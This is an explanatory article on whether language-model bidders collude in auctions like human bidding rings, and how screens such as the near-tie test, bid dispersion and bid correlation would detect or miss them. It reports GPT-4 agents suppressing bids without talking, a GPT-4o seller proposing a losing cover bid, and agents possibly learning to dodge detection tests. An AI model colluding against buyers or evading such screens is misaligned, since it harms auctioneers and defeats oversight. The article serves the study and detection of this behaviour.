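Human bidding rings usually talk, choose a winner in advance and submit cover bids to protect that bidder. The best-supported finding about language models is only that pairs of GPT-4 agents that could not talk to each other bid well below an item's value under one of two prompts. In the table, "shown" means an auction experiment measured the behavior, "suggested" means the evidence is indirect, and "untested" means no published auction experiment appears to have checked for it.

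| | Human bid rigging | Language-model bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the winner | Rotation, incumbency, a private auction or a tie | Suggested: sellers with a chat channel proposed taking turns |
| Messages | Cartels usually talk, but some laboratory pairs coordinated silently | Shown: agents bid low without messages |
| Cover bids | Common | Suggested: one seller asked another to make a losing offer |
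| Side payments | Some rings pay members, others do without | Untested |
| Punishing a bidder that breaks the scheme | Price wars interrupted some cartels | Untested in auctions, suggested in pricing |
| Number of bidders | Rings of seven and ten dairies, but silent laboratory collusion only in pairs | Shown for two, suggested to weaken with more |
| Speed of onset | Immediate if members agree in advance, within 25 periods in the laboratory | Shown within 300 auctions |
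| Loss to the auctioneer | Varies widely between cases | Shown: 22 percent less revenue under one prompt than the other |

All four entries marked "shown" rest on the auctions run by Fish and colleagues, so a single failed replication would weaken all of them.

### What the experiments left out

A human ring often struggles to find out which member values a contract most. The GPT-4 agents didn't face this problem, because they all had the same value for winning and a coin toss settled ties. They also had no way to pay each other, so the lack of side payments in these auctions isn't evidence that language models couldn't arrange them. An experimenter could test this by giving each agent a private value and letting it send a rival part of its profit after each auction.

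Human rings use cover bids partly to deceive the buyer. To protect its own win, GPT-4o proposed that it ask for $70 and another seller ask for $71. Nothing in the message suggests that the higher ask was also meant to deceive a buyer.

The GPT-4 agents bid low far sooner than Tai's Q-learning sellers, which trained for 100,000 auctions, but not obviously sooner than people do. Even 300 auctions would be a long time for most firms. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) examined Japanese municipal construction auctions from 2004 to 2018. The average firm in the data took part in about 23 auctions and won three.

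The evidence on punishment is harder to compare. In theory, sellers who care less about the future find it harder to keep prices high, and a 1993 laboratory experiment by Feinberg and Husted found this effect in people. Fish and colleagues tested for it in their pricing experiment by telling agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

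This seems to count against the idea that fear of retaliation kept prices high. But the instruction didn't specify how strongly to prefer earlier profit, and a seller with only a mild preference would still have good reason to avoid a price war. A sharper test would be to tell the agents that each period had, say, an 80 percent chance of being the last.

The losses are also hard to compare. In Ohio school-milk auctions, dairies accused of collusion won contracts at an average of 13.8 cents per half-pint, about 5 percent more than the 13.1 cents average in auctions without them. The school districts may have differed in other ways. The 22 percent loss in the GPT-4 auctions comes from comparing two prompts, not colluding bidders with competing ones.

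US antitrust law requires an agreement between competitors, some "meeting of the minds". Tai notes that such an agreement may be impossible to establish when algorithms don't explicitly coordinate.

### Bids that vary too little

Competition authorities use screens to decide which markets to investigate. Kawai and colleagues caution that screens can't replace testimony or records of communication.

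One common screen looks for bids that are unusually close together. The investigator divides the standard deviation of the bids in each auction by their average, then compares the result with similar auctions. Bids should vary somewhat when firms estimate their costs separately, and agreement among the firms may reduce that variation.

This screen would give the wrong answer in the earlier invented example of ten auctions for a $100 item. Competition pushes bids together when bidders share a known value, so competing bidders both bid $99 and their bids have no spread. If two bidders suppress their bids to $60, those bids have no spread either. Rotating bidders bid $60 and $45, a spread of 14 percent, which makes them look the most competitive.

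The screen makes more sense with private values. If two competing bidders have values drawn uniformly between $0 and $100, their bids differ by about $17 on average, so two bidders who always tied at $1 would stand out.

The temperature setting would also affect the result. When Xu and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1.4, the dispersion of their agents' bids rose from 10.1 to 18.1. An auctioneer could therefore mistake the narrow spread of bids at a low temperature for collusion, or miss collusion between agents that run at a high temperature.

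### Losing bids that ignore costs

In *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, Porter and Zona (1993) studied state highway contracts on which several members of a ring usually bid. One member bid seriously and the others submitted cover bids. A losing firm that tried to win should have based its bid on its costs, but a cover bid only has to be too high to win.

The screen works roughly as follows:

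1. Find measures of each firm's cost, such as its distance from the site and how much other work it has.
2. Set aside the lowest bid in each auction and rank the rest.
3. Check whether firms with lower costs tend to rank lower among those remaining bids.
4. Repeat the check for firms outside the suspected ring.

Porter and Zona found that the ranking of outsiders' bids was related to costs, while the ranking of the ring's higher bids was not.

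The logs of the Fish auctions would be no use here because each auction had two bidders, which leaves only one losing bid and nothing to rank. Both agents also had the same value. Auctions with three bidders and private values, like those run by Shah and colleagues, would be suitable. Experimenters would have an advantage over investigators because they know each bidder's exact value.

However, a language model whose bids depend little on its own value would also fail the screen. Experimenters should therefore run the screen on single auctions first. If losing bids follow values there but not in a repeated series, collusion becomes a more plausible explanation.

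### The near-tie test

Firms can take turns winning without colluding, because a firm busy with its last contract may have higher costs and lose the next auction. Kawai and colleagues distinguish this from collusion by comparing bidders that barely won with bidders that barely lost.

Suppose a seller thinks it has a 42 percent chance of winning a contract if it bids $89, 40 percent at $90 and 38 percent at $91. If it bids $90, it has a 2 percent chance of narrowly losing because its rival's best bid is between $89 and $90, and a 2 percent chance of narrowly winning because that bid is between $90 and $91. So the seller has an even chance of winning a near tie. A busy firm would bid higher and win less often overall, but it would still win about half of its near ties.

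The test therefore measures each firm's recent wins before the auction and calculates

β = average for narrow losers − average for narrow winners.

Competition should make β close to zero. If firms take turns, narrow losers will have won more recently, and β will be positive.

In this invented log, two language-model sellers compete for ten contracts, and the lower bid wins. Their costs vary by contract.

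| Auction | A's bid | B's bid | Winner | Margin | Previous winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $138 | $145 | A | $7 | – |
| 2 | $141 | $140 | B | $1 | A |
| 3 | $139 | $140 | A | $1 | B |
| 4 | $128 | $141 | A | $13 | A |
| 5 | $142 | $141 | B | $1 | A |
| 6 | $146 | $134 | B | $12 | B |
| 7 | $139 | $140 | A | $1 | B |
| 8 | $141 | $140 | B | $1 | A |
| 9 | $148 | $137 | B | $11 | B |
| 10 | $140 | $141 | A | $1 | B |

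The winner changes from one auction to the next in six of nine cases, and chance alone would produce at least that many changes about a quarter of the time. But in all six near ties, each decided by $1, the loser had won the previous auction, which would happen by chance once in 64 tries. If we count only wins in the previous auction, narrow losers average 1 and narrow winners average 0, so β is 1.

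An investigator with more data wouldn't need a fixed cutoff of $1. Kawai and colleagues fit one line to the winners and another to the losers, giving more weight to closer bids, and measure the gap between the lines where the margin reaches zero.

The result also depends on how many past auctions an experimenter counts wins over. If two sellers alternated strictly, each would always have won one of the last two auctions, so a test that counted wins over two auctions would not detect the alternation. Counting wins over one or three auctions would reveal it.

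### The near-tie test on real cartels

Kawai and colleagues first tried the test in Ohio, where, according to testimony, three dairies had agreed not to undercut whichever of them had supplied a district the year before. Incumbents won about 86 percent of the time in the accused dairies' auctions and 81 percent in auctions without those dairies, so win rates alone barely distinguished the two groups. In near ties between the accused dairies, the winner was 38 percentage points more likely than the loser to be the incumbent. In the other auctions the gap was only 7 points, which could easily be due to chance. These figures exclude two years in which the cartel had reportedly broken down.

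The Ohio result supports the test, although the 38-point estimate comes from only 266 bids and has a standard error of 18 points.

In the 11,207 Japanese auctions, narrow losers had won 0.14 standard deviations more work over the previous 90 days than narrow winners. The gap was 0.24 among higher bids, where collusion is more likely, and statistically indistinguishable from zero among lower ones. The gap in incumbency, however, persisted among lower bids. Narrow winners were 32 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to be incumbents there, compared with 26 points among higher bids. Collusion may have extended to the lower bids, or incumbents may have had an advantage that the test doesn't account for. Nobody has charged any of these firms with colluding in these auctions.

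### Why language models could fail the near-tie test innocently

Kawai and colleagues warn that near ties need not be random if firms know each other's costs and can bid for free. Their proof relies on bids being costly to prepare. In its simplest version, if a bid costs k to prepare and a near tie means a margin below e, a competitive firm's chance of winning a near tie is at least

½ × (1 − e/k).

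For a preparation cost of $100 and a margin of $5, the chance is at least 47.5 percent. Language-model agents in these experiments pay nothing to bid, so the formula gives no minimum chance for them.

Two competitive bidders could easily fail the test, because bidders who each try to undercut the other's last bid by as little as possible may alternate wins without either losing on purpose. If two sellers start $1 apart and each undercuts the other's last bid by $1, every auction is a near tie, and every loser won the previous auction.

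Some randomness in the agents' bids would make near ties less predictable and the test more reliable. Experimenters could also charge agents a small fee for each bid.

Two agents that tie at exactly the same low bid would escape the test, because the auctioneer's coin toss picks the winner.

### Missing close bids

*Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) found that winning bids in Japanese procurement auctions tended to be isolated, with surprisingly few losing bids just above them. An investigator can look for this pattern by subtracting the lowest rival bid from each bid, plotting the differences, and checking for a gap around zero.

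A large gap is suspicious because the winner could have charged more. Suppose a seller with a cost of $100 bids $140 and wins 30 percent of the time, for an expected profit of $12. If rivals almost never bid between $140 and $145, the seller could bid $145, still win 29 percent of the time, and expect to earn $13.05. A competitive seller that knew this would raise its bid. Chassang and colleagues show that extreme versions of the pattern are inconsistent with competition whatever information the firms have.

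If the screen were adapted to first-price auctions, it would flag language-model agents that rotated, with one bidding $60 and the other $45, because the winner could have bid $46 and still won. It would not flag two agents that both bid $60. Experimenters know that the item is worth $100, so they could catch those agents by calculating that either one would raise its expected profit from $20 to $39 by bidding $61 instead.

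An agent could fail either check simply because it bids badly. The GPT-4 agent in the earlier example won its first auction by an enormous margin because it was still learning. The screens were designed for firms with some idea of what a different bid would earn, so experimenters should first confirm that their agents can find a profitable bid.

### A screen that researchers have run on language models

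Xu and colleagues measured the correlation between language-model bidders, which is also an established way to screen for cartels. It averaged 0.053 for agents running on the same model at a temperature of 0.3.

This correlation is too small to flag any one pair. Over 200 auctions, two unrelated bidders would show a correlation stronger than 0.10 in either direction about one time in six by chance. Xu and colleagues could detect the effect only by averaging across 60 pairs.

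The researchers also measured how strongly bids move together in a real market, using 77,684 bids from 39 bidders that compete to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. To flag no more than 5 percent of presumably innocent pairs, the screen would have to ignore correlations below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on how strictly one excludes pairs that might share an operator or infrastructure. Collecting more bids didn't lower the threshold. Some pairs with correlations as high as 0.992 belonged to a single operator, which is lawful.

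These bidders were not language models, and other markets could have lower thresholds. Still, a correlation of 0.053 is so far below them that an auctioneer using this screen would probably never notice it.

Researchers need bids from known cartels and known competitors to judge how accurate a screen is. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026), a study of public contracts in the Swiss canton of Ticino, uses 1,060 bids from a cartel and 229 from after it ended. Experimenters could easily produce such data with language models by instructing some agents to collude and others to compete, but a screen that detected instructed collusion might still miss collusion that arises tacitly.

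Colluding firms may also learn to avoid detection. Kawai and Nakabayashi found that a bid-rigging test no longer flagged firms after an intervention, although other evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and hiding it. Experimenters could check whether language-model agents do the same by telling them which test will be used on their bids.

### How real auctions differ

The Fish auctions were simpler than most commercial auctions. They had two permanent bidders, a fixed value and no reserve price, and price alone determined the winner.

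Values usually change from one auction to the next, which makes low bids harder to sustain. In their pricing experiments, Fish and colleagues found that high prices persisted when demand changed randomly, but they didn't repeat that test for auctions.

Real bidders also change from auction to auction. The Japanese auctions averaged 6.8 bidders, from a pool of 3,377 firms, so a pair of firms that kept prices high would often have faced a bidder who didn't cooperate. Some municipalities kept their reserve price secret. Buyers rejected the lowest bid in about 12.5 percent of these auctions, a risk that could discourage firms from bidding too high.

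Many buyers consider more than price. Agencies in Ticino assessed firms' references, schedules and environmental record, although the lowest bid won every tender during the cartel period. Advertising platforms often adjust bids for the expected quality of the ad. A bidder that loses under such rules may not know whether its rival won on price or quality, which would make it harder to punish cheating. Investigators can still use the near-tie test by comparing total scores instead of bids.

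The experiments more closely resemble the reverse auctions that Tai considers suitable for small, uniform government contracts for commodities and routine services, where price is the only criterion.

Competing firms may also use different models or prompts. In the pricing experiments, an agent with the prompt that favored high prices charged less when its rival had the more competitive prompt, but both agents still charged more than the competitive price.

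The GPT-4 agents' bids went straight into the auction, while a firm might require a manager's approval. A manager might reject low bids to win more auctions, or approve them to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### Where companies use language models

The clearest recent examples of commercial use involve pricing. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. OpenAI's custom chatbot store also offers pricing assistants, so competing sellers could end up using assistants with identical instructions.

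*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint for building shopping and merchant agents that Anthropic released on September 2, 2026. The blueprint isn't evidence that merchants use such agents.

None of these examples is a documented case of a language model preparing a tender or placing a bid, so we can't infer from them how common that is. Other software already places many bids for online advertising space. Tai notes that little is publicly known about the algorithms firms use, which makes it hard to say how closely they resemble the bidders in these experiments.
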